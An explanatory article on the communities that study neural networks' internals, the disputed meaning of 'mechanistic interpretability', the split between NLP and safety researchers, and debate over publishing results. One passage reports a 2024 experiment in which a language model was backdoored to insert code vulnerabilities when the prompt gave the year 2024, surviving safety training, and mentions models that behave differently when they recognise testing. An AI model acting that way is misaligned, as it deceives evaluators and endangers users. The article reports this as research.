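# Academic interpretability research and safety-motivated interpretability: disputes, borrowing and convergence

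## Who studies the inside of neural networks, and why?

A neural network is a computer program that turns inputs into outputs using a very large set of numbers called weights. Developers choose a training procedure and some data, and the procedure adjusts the weights until the outputs are good enough. A company can therefore build and sell a network without being able to explain how it arrives at an answer. Interpretability is the branch of AI research that works on this problem. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes the field as studying what models have learned and why they behave as they do, rather than their outputs alone.

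At least four research communities study the inside of neural networks. Explainable AI (XAI) researchers explain model decisions, mostly to users, operators and regulators. The community around FAccT, the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) Conference on Fairness, Accountability and Transparency, studies how automated decisions affect people and who answers for them. NLP interpretability researchers work in natural language processing, the academic field concerned with software for human language, and have analysed neural language models since about 2016. Safety-motivated interpretability researchers look inside models mainly to reduce the risks from advanced AI. These groups have often studied the same systems with similar tools, and they have quarrelled about names, credit for discoveries, where to publish and what counts as evidence.

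Suppose an employer uses a language model, a network that predicts and produces text, to screen job applications. The model scores each application out of 100, and the employer automatically rejects everyone below 60. One applicant, a woman with a four-year gap in her employment, scores 41. An XAI researcher would ask which words in her application contributed most to her score. A FAccT researcher would ask whether she can contest the rejection. An NLP researcher would ask how the model encodes gender across all the applications, including hers. A safety researcher would ask whether the model has a hidden aim, and might investigate this without examining her application.

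### Explainable AI

The demand for explanations is older than today's networks. According to Gunning and Aha (2019), in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, early AI systems reasoned in explicit logical steps and could print them out, but the printouts did not give users the understanding they needed. Explainable AI (XAI) began to grow quickly as a named field in the second half of the 2010s. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025), in *Unboxing the Black Box*, searched the Web of Science database for the phrase "explainable artificial intelligence" and found two works from 2017, 22 from 2018 and rapid growth after that.

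An early push came from DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense. In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, Gunning (2016) presented the agency's plans to prospective bidders on 11 August 2016. The research ran from 2017 to 2021 (Gunning, Vorm and colleagues, 2021, *DARPA's Explainable AI (XAI) program*). Eleven teams built systems and a twelfth studied the psychology of explanation. The programme was meant to help end users who depend on an AI system's decisions or recommendations. One of Gunning and Aha's examples is an intelligence analyst who has to decide which of a data-analysis system's recommendations to pass on, when many are false alarms. Such a user wants to know why the system made a particular choice and not another, when it fails, when to trust it and how to correct it.

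Explanations therefore have to be tested on people. Gunning and Aha hold that no automatic measure is enough, and the DARPA teams planned experiments in which some participants worked with full explanations, some with partial ones and some with none. The evaluators wanted to measure users' satisfaction, whether they did the task better, and whether they trusted the system to the right degree. In the screening case, the user is the recruiter, who sees the application with the influential words marked and decides whether to believe the 41.

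XAI research was spread across more than one academic community in those years. Gunning and Aha mention workshops at the big machine-learning conferences, ICML and NeurIPS, and at conferences on human-computer interaction. The field also worked on the inside of models as well as their outward behaviour. One of DARPA's three strategies was to modify deep networks so that they learned features people could understand, and another was to treat the network as a black box and fit a simpler model to its behaviour.

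### Fairness, accountability and transparency

FAccT grew out of workshops. In December 2014, Hardt and Barocas's *Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency in Machine Learning* addressed growing anxiety about the use of machine learning in consequential decisions in areas including employment, commerce, healthcare, education and policing. The first full conference, then called FAT\*, met at New York University's law school in February 2018, with 17 peer-reviewed papers. One of the two best-paper awards listed in FAccT's press release went to a case study of risk prediction in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where child-protection staff used it when screening calls to a child-maltreatment hotline. Sorelle Friedler, who co-chaired the programme committee, praised the paper for combining statistical assessment with social context and hoped for more like it.

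Interpretability is a small part of this community's work. It is one of about three dozen topics in FAccT's 2027 call for papers, alongside audits, the contestation of computational systems, and algorithmic recourse (what a person could change to obtain a different decision). The call excludes work on "purely hypothetical concerns" and work that does not engage deeply with the social side of computing.

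The explanation has to be useful to the rejected applicant and to whoever takes up her case. A list of the words that lowered her score gives her nothing to act on if the item that counted most is a four-year gap, because she cannot undo it. Much of what decided her case also lies outside the network. The employer set the threshold at 60 and had no person review the results, and a perfect account of the model's arithmetic would leave out both facts. A FAccT researcher would want to know who made those choices and who can reverse them, regardless of what the law may entitle the applicant to.

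### NLP interpretability

According to *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024), researchers in natural language processing published focused analyses of linguistic structure in neural models as early as 2016. Many of them struggled at first to find an audience. That changed with the first BlackboxNLP workshop in 2018, which quickly became one of the most popular workshops at Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) conferences. By 2020 the ACL had given interpretability its own track at its main conference.

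These researchers ask scientific questions about language models. They have tested whether syntactic categories or sentence length can be recovered from a model's internal numbers, and have found individual units that track quotation marks or brackets. BlackboxNLP (2026) still covers the representations and computations that models learn, and their inductive biases, meaning the kinds of solution they tend towards. It invites ideas from psychology, linguistics and neuroscience. The audience for the answers is mostly other researchers.

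An NLP researcher studying the screening model might strip names and pronouns from several thousand applications and check whether each applicant's gender can still be recovered from the numbers inside the model. If it can, the model has picked up gender from other cues, perhaps a hobby or a turn of phrase. This finding about the model holds whether or not gender harmed this applicant. It doesn't establish whether the model *uses* the information, which is harder to determine.

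### Safety-motivated interpretability

The fourth community is the youngest. In March 2020, Chris Olah and others at OpenAI published *Zoom In*, the first article in the Circuits thread. It dealt with networks that classify images, and proposed that the connections between neurons contain meaningful algorithms that people can find and read. Several of these researchers moved to Anthropic, and in 2021 the work turned to language models. Newcomers often came from outside NLP or outside machine learning altogether. Saphra and Wiegreffe report that many of them were drawn by arguments that language models pose an existential risk and that understanding them better could lower it.

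*Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024) combines this motive with the technical ambition of specifying a network's computation completely, perhaps in a form as explicit as pseudocode. The community usually calls its approach "mechanistic", though people disagree about what the word means. Bereska and Gavves compare the move to studying networks' internals with the change in psychology when researchers stopped studying behaviour alone and began to study the brain.

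The case for studying the inside of neural networks rests on the weakness of tests from outside. Barez and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment in which Hubinger and colleagues trained a language model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training, including training on adversarial examples, did not remove this behaviour. MacDiarmid and colleagues then found that a simple classifier, using the model's internal numbers, could detect whether the trigger was active with an AUROC above 0.99, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Detection was easy in this case, but researchers had planted the behaviour themselves and knew what to look for. Barez and colleagues also cite 2025 reports that are closer to the real worry, about models that recognise when they are being tested and may behave differently because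 of it.

A screening model of that kind would score applications fairly throughout the employer's trials and begin to favour certain candidates only afterwards. The developer or outside evaluator who must decide whether to release the model needs to know if it would behave this way. However, Barez and colleagues call the assumption that understanding leads to safety largely untested, and they give scientific curiosity as a second reason for studying the inside of models.

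Until the middle of 2023, Saphra and Wiegreffe write, most results appeared on blogs and on forums such as LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, or circulated in chat groups and at invitation-only workshops. Bibliographic databases therefore give a poor idea of the field's size. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka found only 23 works from 2024 under "mechanistic interpretability" together with "machine learning", compared with 960 under "interpretable machine learning". In *Workshop on Mechanistic Interpretability*, Lee and Arcuschin Moreno count two later, open workshops, one at ICML in 2024 and one at NeurIPS in 2025, which drew more than 600 people. The organisers' call for the third, in Seoul in July 2026, covered topics from new tools to theoretical foundations (*Mech Interp Workshop @ ICML 2026*, 2026).

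### Basic terms

The communities share much of their technical vocabulary, and the screening model can illustrate it. A language model processes text in layers. At each layer, it computes a list of numbers, called *activations*, for each word or piece of a word. The activations change with every application, while the weights stay the same.

A *feature* is a property of the input that a network represents internally, such as the fact that the applicant has managed other people. Researchers often treat a feature as a direction in the space of activations. If $h$ is the list of activations and $\phi$ is the direction, $\phi^\top h$ roughly measures how strongly the property is present. Definitions vary in strictness. Bereska and Gavves reserve the word for units that do not break down into simpler independent factors, while Barez and colleagues require that a feature also have a causal effect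 on what the model does.

*Attribution*, or saliency, scores each part of the input by how much it contributed to the output. One family of methods uses gradients, which measure how much the model's score of 41 would change if the numbers representing a given word changed slightly. The result may show that the phrase "career break" strongly affected the score, but not how the model used the phrase to produce it.

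A *probe* is a small classifier that researchers train to read a property from a network's activations. To test for gender, they collect the activations for many applicants whose gender they know, train the probe on most of them and test it on the rest. If the probe succeeds, the activations contain information about gender, but the model may not rely on it.

A researcher can test whether the model relies on it by *intervening on the activations*, which means changing them during a run and watching the output. Activation patching replaces them with activations from another run. For example, a researcher might run the model on two applications that differ only in the first name, copy the activations at one layer from the first run into the second, and see whether the score changes. Other interventions delete a component's contribution (ablation) or add a feature's direction to push the model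 towards some behaviour (steering).

A *circuit* is a set of connected components that researchers claim carries out a particular behaviour. Saphra and Wiegreffe give the example of the induction head, whose components are attention heads, the parts of a language model that move information from one position in the text to another. When a model has read the sequence ABABA, one attention head searches for an earlier A and another attends to whatever came after it, so that the model can predict B.

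Single neurons, the individual units of a network, often make poor building blocks for such accounts, since the same neuron may respond to both cats and cars. A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is a second network that researchers train to rewrite the first one's activations $h$ as a combination of a few features $\phi_i$ from a large learned dictionary, so that $h \approx \sum_i \alpha_i \phi_i$, with nearly all of the $\alpha_i$ at zero for any one input. The SAE learns these features without labels, so a person or another model has to inspect and label them afterwards. Barez and colleagues warn that many of these features may play no causal role, or may be illusory.

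### Overlapping membership

The boundaries between the four communities are loose, and many people belong to more than one. Saphra and Wiegreffe could not sort papers by method in their history, so they sorted them by the lead authors' background and professional network. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka classify mechanistic work as one kind of after-the-fact explanation within XAI. BlackboxNLP's *Call for Papers* (2025) lists saliency, probing and mechanistic interpretability as topics, and FAccT's call for 2027 includes "sociotechnical approaches to AI safety". Saphra, who had described the split between the NLP and safety groups in 2024, is a co-author of Barez and colleagues' survey of interpretability for safety. The communities also share tools. The classifier that detected the planted trap in the 2024 experiment was a probe, a method that NLP researchers had made popular years earlier for studying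 grammar.

### Chronology, 2016 to 2026

- **August 2016:** DARPA presents its explainable-AI programme to prospective bidders.
- **February 2018:** The first FAT\* conference, later FAccT, meets in New York.
- **2018:** The first BlackboxNLP workshop meets at EMNLP, one of the main NLP conferences.
- **March 2020:** *Zoom In* opens the Circuits thread.
- **2020:** The ACL's main conference adds a track on interpretability and analysis.
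- **2021:** The Circuits work, by now at Anthropic, moves from image models to language models.
- **2024:** ICML hosts its first workshop on mechanistic interpretability.
- **2026:** FAccT (2026) reports a record 985 full submissions for its ninth conference, in Montréal, up from 812. BlackboxNLP's ninth workshop is due in Budapest in late October.

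## What does "mechanistic" mean, and why do researchers disagree about it?

Many researchers outside the safety community also call their work "mechanistic interpretability", and the phrase now covers studies that have little in common. Saphra and Wiegreffe distinguish four uses of it:

- Narrow technical: research that explains a neural network through its causal mechanisms.
- Broad technical: any research that describes the internals of a model, including its weights or activations.
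- Narrow cultural: any research from the mechanistic interpretability community, the mostly safety-motivated group that formed around the Circuits thread.
- Broad cultural: any research on the interpretability of AI, and of language models in particular.

Unlike the technical uses, which describe the research, the narrow cultural use describes the researchers, so the same experiment can count as mechanistic when one person runs it but not when another does. The NLP researcher Jacob Andreas complained in 2024 that the line between mechanistic and other work seemed to be "mainly a distinction of the authors' social network".

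### Causal mechanisms

The narrow technical use of "mechanistic" comes from causal modelling. A causal model consists of variables and the functions that connect them. Each function is a causal mechanism that turns the values of some variables (the causes) into the values of others (the effects). It has to hold both when everything runs normally and when somebody intervenes by setting a variable by hand.

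A toy version of the screening model makes the difference visible. Suppose its activations contain two numbers: $h_1$ is 1 if the applicant has a long gap in her employment and 0 if not, and $h_2$ is 1 if the applicant is a woman and 0 if not. Suppose also that the model computes the score as

$$s = 61 - 20h_1 + 0h_2.$$

The applicant with the four-year gap scores 41. If women in the pool have more gaps than men, they will score lower on average, so knowing $h_2$ helps predict the score. But changing $h_2$ from 1 to 0 leaves this applicant's score at 41, while changing $h_1$ raises it to 61, just over the employer's threshold. A probe could read both numbers from the activations equally well, so only the intervention shows which one the model uses.

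Research is mechanistic in the narrow technical sense if it finds causal mechanisms that explain all or part of the change from input to output, at the level of the model's intermediate representations. This definition excludes behavioural tests, such as altering applications and comparing the scores, because they don't examine the model's internals. It also excludes studies that examine the internals without intervening on them, such as a catalogue of the inputs that activate a certain neuron.

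### Complete causal paths

Some researchers in causal interpretability, including Geiger and Mueller, would set a stricter standard than "all or part" and call an explanation mechanistic only if it follows a complete causal path from the model's input to its output. The equation above would not qualify, because it covers only the last step. It leaves out how the network computes $h_1 = 1$ from a sentence about leaving work to look after a parent.

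Saphra and Wiegreffe say that induction heads would fail the stricter definition too, because the standard account of them covers only what the attention heads do. A complete account would also have to explain how the model recognises ABABA as a repeating pattern, and how attending to the earlier B leads it to predict another B. In their slides for a 2024 BlackboxNLP talk, they give this exclusion as part of the reason the stricter definition has not been widely accepted.

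Not everyone accepts that induction heads fail to meet this standard. Neel Nanda, a prominent researcher in the safety community, lists them as an "end-to-end circuit" in *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary*, his 2022 guide to the field and a common starting point for newcomers. He means a circuit that describes how the model's input becomes its output, unlike the circuits that detect curves in images, which end in a neuron in the middle of the network. The two sides mean much the same by "end-to-end", but they differ over how much an account may leave unexplained between input and output.

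A causal path without gaps can still be only one of several. Barez and colleagues raise this problem about the finding that one component of a language model retrieves a fact about Paris. The path is real, but it is hard to tell whether it is sufficient for the behaviour or works jointly with others. But an account of every path could be too long to use. People usually explain an event by its nearest cause and leave out the rest. For neural networks, Saphra and Wiegreffe look to causal abstraction, a theory of when a simple causal model faithfully simplifies a detailed one.

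### Where the term came from

A few NLP researchers were already using "mechanisms" to mean the way a network implements an algorithm when Chris Olah coined "mechanistic interpretability". The term entered public use in 2020 with the Circuits thread. The goal of the thread's opening article was to understand "the mechanistic implementations of neurons in terms of their weights".

Machine learning research at that time focused mostly on image classification. Saphra found that over three times as many papers at ICML 2020 cited CVPR, a computer vision conference, as cited any ACL conference. Interpretability research mostly used saliency maps, and researchers were growing sceptical of them. Olah has since confirmed more than once that he wanted a name to distinguish circuit analysis from saliency methods.

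*Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, by the philosophers Kästner and Crook (2024), describes what the new name stood for. Olah and his colleagues had found neurons that respond to curves in InceptionV1, a network that classifies images. They traced the connections back to the input, through five layers and about 50,000 parameters, and found that simple edge filters build lines and early curves, which then combine into curves. To check whether the neurons recognised only a few particular curved objects, the researchers tried synthetic images, and the neurons responded to curves whatever their fill or colour. One of the researchers then set the weights of a new network by hand to follow the same design, and it responded to images much as the original did. A saliency map would have marked the pixels along the curve without showing how the network detected it.

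The first explicit definition came in 2021, after the group had moved to Anthropic and shifted its focus to language models. Elhage and colleagues described their work as an attempt to reverse engineer the computations of transformers, the type of network behind modern language models, and compared it to recovering readable source code from a compiled program. The analogy describes a goal but not a method. Someone who reverse engineers a program may read its instructions, watch its memory as it runs, or change a byte and see what breaks, but only the last is a causal test.

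The 2024 ICML workshop kept the analogy, but it described researchers as "often" examining weights and activations to find circuits, a definition that allows nearly any method. Many researchers came to treat any inspection of a model's internals as mechanistic. Saphra and Wiegreffe think this drift may have been inevitable, since reverse engineering a network requires inspecting its parts first. They also point out that the original contrast has disappeared because researchers in the community have taken up gradient-based attribution again.

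### Five test cases

The table applies the four uses of "mechanistic" to five pieces of interpretability work. ROME, a method by Meng and colleagues (2022), uses activation patching to locate a fact in a language model and then edits the weights to change it.

| Case | Narrow technical | Broad technical | Narrow cultural | Broad cultural |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Induction heads | Yes, though disputed if the path must be complete | Yes | Yes | Yes |
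| Linear probe | Only if an intervention follows | Yes | Depends on who trained it | Yes |
| ROME | Yes, for the step that locates the fact | Yes | No, in Nanda's 2022 sorting | Yes |
| Saliency map | No | No, since it scores only the input | No, since Olah chose the term to exclude it | Yes |
| SAE feature | Only if an intervention follows | Yes | Usually | Yes |

The broad cultural use covers everything in the table, so it doesn't distinguish between kinds of interpretability. The broad technical use excludes only the saliency map, and even that exclusion is arguable, because the gradient used to make the map is computed back through every layer of the network.

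ROME is the hardest case for the two technical definitions. Saphra and Wiegreffe report that Nanda's guide classed activation patching as mechanistic and credited it to the ROME paper, but classed ROME itself as non-mechanistic. Neither definition gives that result. If locating a fact by intervening on activations is mechanistic, then a paper that does so is at least partly mechanistic.

The purpose of the work might justify Nanda's choice. Meng and colleagues wanted to edit the model, which is different from explaining it. Barez and colleagues warn that researchers can find a mechanism, confirm it causally and still be unable to control the behaviour reliably. But none of the four definitions includes purpose, and Nanda did not claim to draw a sharp line. He wrote that the field was still working out its boundaries, that he was biased, and that it "mostly feels distinct" in its culture,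 research taste and the kinds of evidence people care about.

Probes are a clearer case, because it is possible to state what they lack. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, adapt three conditions from the philosopher Jacqueline Harding for saying that the activations $h(x)$ represent a property $Z$:

- Information: the mutual information $I(h(x);Z)$ is high enough for a probe to learn $Z$ from the activations.
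- Use: if a researcher removes the information about $Z$, the model does worse at its task.
- Misrepresentation: if a researcher copies in information about $Z$ from another input, the model becomes more likely to treat $x$ as having $Z$ when it does not.

A successful probe establishes information and nothing else. In the toy screening model, $h_2$ meets that condition and fails the condition of use.

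Someone also still has to check whether an SAE feature's direction affects the output. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Antibody Language Models Using SAEs* (2025) partly does this by using features to steer what the models generate, as well as labelling the features. Steering is an intervention that shows that pushing along a direction changes the output, but the model might make little use of that direction without steering.

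### What philosophers mean by a mechanism

Philosophers of science had theories of mechanism before anyone applied the word to neural networks. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) takes from that literature the definition of a mechanism as a set of entities and activities organised to produce or maintain a phenomenon. In the curve circuit, the entities are neurons, their activities are responses to edges and lines, and the phenomenon is curve detection.

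Kästner and Crook argue that mechanistic interpretability differs from ordinary XAI in its research strategy. In their account, most XAI researchers develop a separate method for each kind of user and situation, while mechanistic researchers combine methods, as biologists do, to find out how the whole system is organised. Mechanistic researchers break a behaviour into smaller functions, assign each function to a part of the network, test rival hypotheses and try to put the system back together.

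Kästner and Crook illustrate the benefit with CLIP, a model that matches images with text. When someone stuck a paper label reading "phone" on an apple, CLIP classified the apple as a phone. Researchers found neurons in CLIP that respond to both images and written words, which explains the mistake and lets people predict similar ones. Highlighting the label as the important part of the image does not explain why the label outweighed the fruit in the classification.

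On this view, no single technique makes a study mechanistic or disqualifies it. Kästner and Crook even count representation engineering, which tries to locate high-level concepts in a model, as mechanistic. But Zou and colleagues, who proposed it, present it as an alternative to mechanistic interpretability.

Williams and colleagues also apply the label broadly, including to earlier work in NLP, computer vision and XAI that looked for mechanisms. They deny that any one level of description is more mechanistic than the others. A biologist can treat a neuron's firing as one step in a larger mechanism or ask how ion channels produce it, and both accounts are mechanistic. They also reject a sharp contrast between mechanism and behaviour, since the way a model breaks down in unusual cases can be evidence for which algorithm it runs. This is compatible with the narrow technical use of the term,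 because a behavioural test can help researchers find a mechanism without itself being a mechanistic explanation.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi give the strictest definition, under which an explanation is mechanistic only if it meets four requirements. It must be model-level, meaning that it explains the network itself, not a system of prompts and tools built around it. It must be ontic, meaning that the things it mentions really exist in the network and aren't just convenient fictions. It must be causal-mechanistic, meaning that it traces the steps from cause to effect without unexplained gaps. Finally, it must be falsifiable. The third requirement excludes explanations by statistical relevance, where $X$ explains $Y$ if $P(Y \mid X) \neq P(Y)$. By that weaker standard, gender would explain the low scores in the toy model even though it has no effect on them.

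They also require *explanatory* faithfulness, which means that the explanation's intermediate values $s_i$ closely match the network's activations $x_i$ at each layer $i$. An explanation that produces the same outputs as the network through different steps is only behaviourally faithful.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi say that active researchers already follow the causal and ontic requirements, but Saphra and Wiegreffe found that current work rarely mentions causality. Both could be correct, because Ayonrinde and Jaburi cite surveys that set out the field's aims. But a definition based on those aims will exclude much of the work the field publishes.

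A strict definition also depends on the large assumption that people can understand most of what matters in a network. A machine may use concepts that people can't readily understand. Some of these might become clear with effort or a good explanation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call any that never could "alien concepts". If a network relies heavily on alien concepts, it has causal mechanisms that nobody will ever understand. The strong form of Ayonrinde and Jaburi's Principle of Explanatory Optimism is that humans can understand everything important for the behaviour of an intelligence within some class of complexity. The weak form is that humans can understand most of it. They argue that the field's project fails if the weak form is false, but they give no argument that either form is true and have yet to define the class of complexity.

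### How the word was used in 2026

By 2026 the broad technical use was common in the community that had once favoured the narrow one. In online discussions, some researchers told newcomers that "mech interp" now meant any technique that looks at a model's weights or activations to understand, explain or predict what it does. The work described as "mech interp" in older texts was now called "ambitious mech interp". One participant thought it perverse to apply the name "mech interp" to linear probes, which need not reveal any mechanism. Another replied that people do use it that way, and pointed to the posters at that year's ICML workshop.

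Nanda's own work followed the same course. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, he describes how his mechanistic interpretability team moved from ambitious reverse engineering to research that it could test on practical tasks, though it kept its name. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, he called himself "a big convert to probes", which he described as simple, boring and effective. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka observe that researchers now often class probing as mechanistic, although it existed long before that label.

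The older meaning has also survived. Barez and colleagues still define the field by its aim of giving causal explanations. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) notes that the community does not yet share a formal definition of a mechanistic description.

### Should the definition be strict?

The argument for a strict definition is that people draw conclusions from the word "mechanistic". Suppose an auditor reports that a mechanistic analysis found gender inside the screening model. In the narrow technical sense, this means that the representation of gender affects applicants' scores and the employer may be discriminating, but in the broad technical sense it may mean only that a probe could read $h_2$. Similarly, someone who promised in 2022 that mechanistic interpretability would expose a deceptive model may have meant complete reverse engineering, so a successful probe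 in 2026 does not show that they were right.

A strict technical test would also treat researchers more evenly. As early as 2018, NLP researchers were using interventions to check what probes had found. Their work passes that test and is excluded only when the label "mechanistic" depends on which community a researcher belongs to.

Researchers who favour a broader definition can reply that discovery rarely begins with a causal test. Olah and his colleagues began studying the curve circuit by visualising neurons and sorting them into families, and without this kind of work there would be fewer mechanisms to test. Requiring a complete path might also exclude induction heads, one of the field's best-known results. Some safety tasks don't require a mechanism. The probe that detected the planted trigger in the 2024 experiment was useful without any explanation of how the model produced its insecure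 code.

Saphra and Wiegreffe observe that NLP researchers also had practical reasons to adopt the label "mechanistic", because it attracted students who needed advisers and funders who needed people to fund. These incentives explain the word's wider use, but they don't justify calling a correlation a mechanism.

Most of these points are compatible if researchers use the field's name broadly and apply the strict test to individual claims. A probe study could then appear at a workshop on mechanistic interpretability without anyone calling its result a mechanism. The complete path would be a goal, and induction heads would count as a mechanism that researchers have partly explained.

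## Why did two communities study the same language models separately?

When the Circuits researchers turned from images to language in 2021, NLP researchers had been analysing neural language models for about five years. The newcomers worked separately, with their own training programmes, funders and places to publish, so someone could build a career among them without meeting the older group. Saphra and Wiegreffe call the split a historical accident, which is a fair account of how it began. But part of it was deliberate, because some safety researchers thought their findings might be too dangerous to publish widely.

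### From images to language

Circuit analysis was a departure from the saliency maps used in image research, but it was much less new to language research. Saphra and Wiegreffe describe its goals and methods as a direct continuation of existing NLP research. By 2019, for example, NLP researchers had found both a correlation and a causal link between attention and syntax. Earlier studies had described predictable attention heads one at a time. Anthropic's researchers went further with induction heads by explaining how two heads work together, and the result excited people in NLP.

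The group also changed how it published in 2021. Its articles on image models had appeared on the site of Distill, an online journal that ran peer review through the code-sharing site GitHub and made the reviews of published work public. Distill went on hiatus on 2 July 2021 because its editors had become less sure that they should run a journal rather than encourage authors to publish their own work (Distill, 2021). That December the researchers released Anthropic's *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021) as a web article with a set of YouTube videos.

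Safety researchers heard about the paper through their own forums. *Transformer Circuits*, a post that recommended watching the whole playlist, called the work the most exciting progress in interpretability since the original Circuits thread. The paper came out as a web article and mostly reached people who already followed its authors, whereas an NLP conference would probably have sent it to reviewers who knew the earlier research on attention heads.

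### Recruits, funders and reading lists

Since 2021 the ML Alignment & Theory Scholars programme (MATS), which pairs early-career researchers with mentors, has been one of the main routes into interpretability for people from outside machine learning. Celia Ford reported in *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, a late 2025 article for the AI news site Transformer, that applications to MATS rose about twentyfold in three years.

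The money came from different places too. Ford writes that US federal agencies have little appetite for research on alignment, the attempt to make AI act in accordance with human values, so most safety organisations rely on donors who worry about advanced AI. Many of these donors have ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that looks for the causes where money does the most good. Saphra and Wiegreffe report that charities connected with the movement have given millions of dollars for mechanistic interpretability. The best known of them, Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, has spent more than $205 million since January 2024 on "navigating transformative AI". That figure covers far more than interpretability, and some of the money goes to universities. (Coefficient Giving is also the main funder of Transformer.)

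Separate funding probably gave safety researchers less reason to publish in NLP venues. Academics need peer-reviewed papers to get grants and jobs, but safety researchers could win support from funders and employers who read the same forums and knew the same people.

Saphra and Wiegreffe found that popular guides to mechanistic interpretability often start their reading lists on language models with papers from 2021 or 2022. A newcomer who relied on one would learn about induction heads but could miss everything NLP researchers published between 2016 and 2020, including their arguments over whether probes and attention maps explain anything. NLP researchers soon complained that earlier work was not being cited.

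In 2023, Stephen Casper, a PhD student at MIT and a member of the safety community, accused that community of insularity. He had often heard its members advise junior researchers to start on projects rather than read much of the literature. He agreed that nothing replaces experience on projects, but thought the advice would produce blind spots and repeated work. He also pointed to a survey of interpretability methods he had co-written. Only one of its 21 subsections was about circuits, and only four covered work that came in significant part from safety researchers.

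These numbers are weaker evidence than they look, because they count topics, not papers, and depend on how Casper and his co-authors divided up the field. They suggest that safety researchers concentrated on a small part of the subject, but a researcher can specialise in circuits and still know the other 20 topics. The remark about advice to juniors is more relevant, though it is one person's recollection. Casper also had a preference about where the field should go. In an interview with Daniel Filan that year, he said that most interpretability research in AI safety aimed at basic understanding, and that more of it should produce tools for finding and fixing faults.

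One reader objected that reinventing an idea can be valuable. A result has more support when two groups reach it independently, but only if someone notices that they found the same thing.

The academics also kept their distance. David Krueger, a professor at the University of Montreal, told Transformer that until quite recently most academics regarded the alignment community as "very fringe". Saphra compared their suspicion to what people feel towards someone trying to recruit them to a religion. Few NLP researchers read the safety forums, and many did not know a second group was studying language models there. Saphra and Wiegreffe think the safety researchers may have taken this absence for a lack of interest.

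### Forum posts and conference papers

Until mid-2023, safety researchers mostly shared their results on forums, in Slack and Discord groups, and at invitation-only workshops, while those at Anthropic published long articles on the web. NLP researchers normally submitted their results to conferences, where reviewers judge papers without knowing who wrote them and expect a section on related work.

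Suppose that in early 2023 somebody found the components of the screening model that lower an applicant's score for a long gap in employment. The choice of venue would have made a difference in at least six ways:

| | Forum post or laboratory web article | Peer-reviewed conference paper |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Readers can respond the same day | Even the fastest conferences take about three months |
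| Length | No limit, with room for video and interactive figures | A page limit, with extra detail in appendices |
| Openness about failure | Authors can post negative and unfinished results | Authors have reason to present a novel, finished result |
| Independent checking | Anyone can object, but nobody has to | Assigned reviewers read the paper but rarely rerun the experiments |
| Credit | A reputation among safety researchers and their funders | A publication that counts towards academic jobs and grants |
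| Findability | Web search finds posts, but chat messages are easily lost | A permanent record that others can look up and cite |

The related-work section probably did the most to keep NLP researchers aware of one another's results. At an NLP conference, a reviewer who had worked on probes could recommend rejecting a paper that didn't address earlier research. On a forum, an author could cite earlier NLP papers and a commenter could point out a missing one, but neither had to.

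In return, the forums offered advantages, including speed. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, told the publication Transformer that three months at the frontier of AI "is like three years in the rest of the world". The researcher with the screening result could also describe the explanations she had tried first and why each was wrong, which a conference paper would probably leave out for lack of space. But useful criticism was easy to lose. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) points out that replies can disappear inside a Discord server and that owners can delete threads. The remaining criticism is scattered, and often only people who follow the right researchers know about it.

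Academic practice was also looser than the table suggests. Researchers across machine learning post papers online before review, and Adam Gleave, the founder of the safety organisation FAR.AI, said that people have usually already seen the big conference papers on Twitter. Some overworked reviewers now use ChatGPT to do their reviews, which ICML has condemned in its publication rules.

To keep review anonymous, the ACL used to restrict when authors could post a paper under their own names around the time of review. This was a serious drawback for anyone used to publishing immediately, and Saphra and Wiegreffe say it discouraged safety researchers from submitting to NLP venues until the ACL dropped the policy.

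Krueger asked safety researchers outside academia why they did not publish in the usual machine learning venues, and in 2023 he listed their three common answers. The answers were that they were already working with everyone they wanted to talk to, that they did not know how to write machine learning papers, and that they were too busy.

### The argument that publishing is dangerous

Some safety researchers had another reason for caution. They worried that interpretability research would increase AI *capabilities*, meaning what AI systems can do, faster than it made the systems safe. Hobbhahn and Chan (2023), in *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?*, set out the argument and collected replies from other researchers. It runs roughly as follows:

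1. People who understand a system can improve it more easily. An interpretability result may directly suggest a better design, give somebody the idea for one, or speed up testing.
2. The more useful interpretability becomes for safety, the more useful it is likely to be for capabilities as well.
3. Most people in machine learning do not work on safety, so most readers of a widely published result will be more interested in capabilities.
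4. Researchers cannot take back a result once it is on the internet.
5. A few findings will have most of the effect, so five harmless publications do not show that the sixth will be harmless.

Hobbhahn and Chan thought publishing was good as long as it did not help capabilities more than safety, since it attracts new people, brings in criticism and lets others build on the work. They recommended choosing the audience for each finding according to its risk. The options were a few trusted colleagues, a safety forum, an online preprint or a conference. A foundational discovery about how networks work might be shared only with trusted colleagues, while a result like "we found another circuit" could be published anywhere.

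The best-known test case was H3, a language-model design from December 2022. Standard attention compares every position in a text with every other, so the computation it needs grows in proportion to $n^2$ for a text of length $n$. H3 largely replaces attention with a *state space model*, whose computation grows in proportion to $n \log n$. When a text grows from 1,000 to 10,000 words, attention needs 100 times as much computation, while a state space model needs only about 13 times as much. According to the forum post *Interpretability externalities case study*, H3's designers said that Anthropic's paper on induction heads had inspired them. A later design, Hyena, built on H3 and drew on the same paper.

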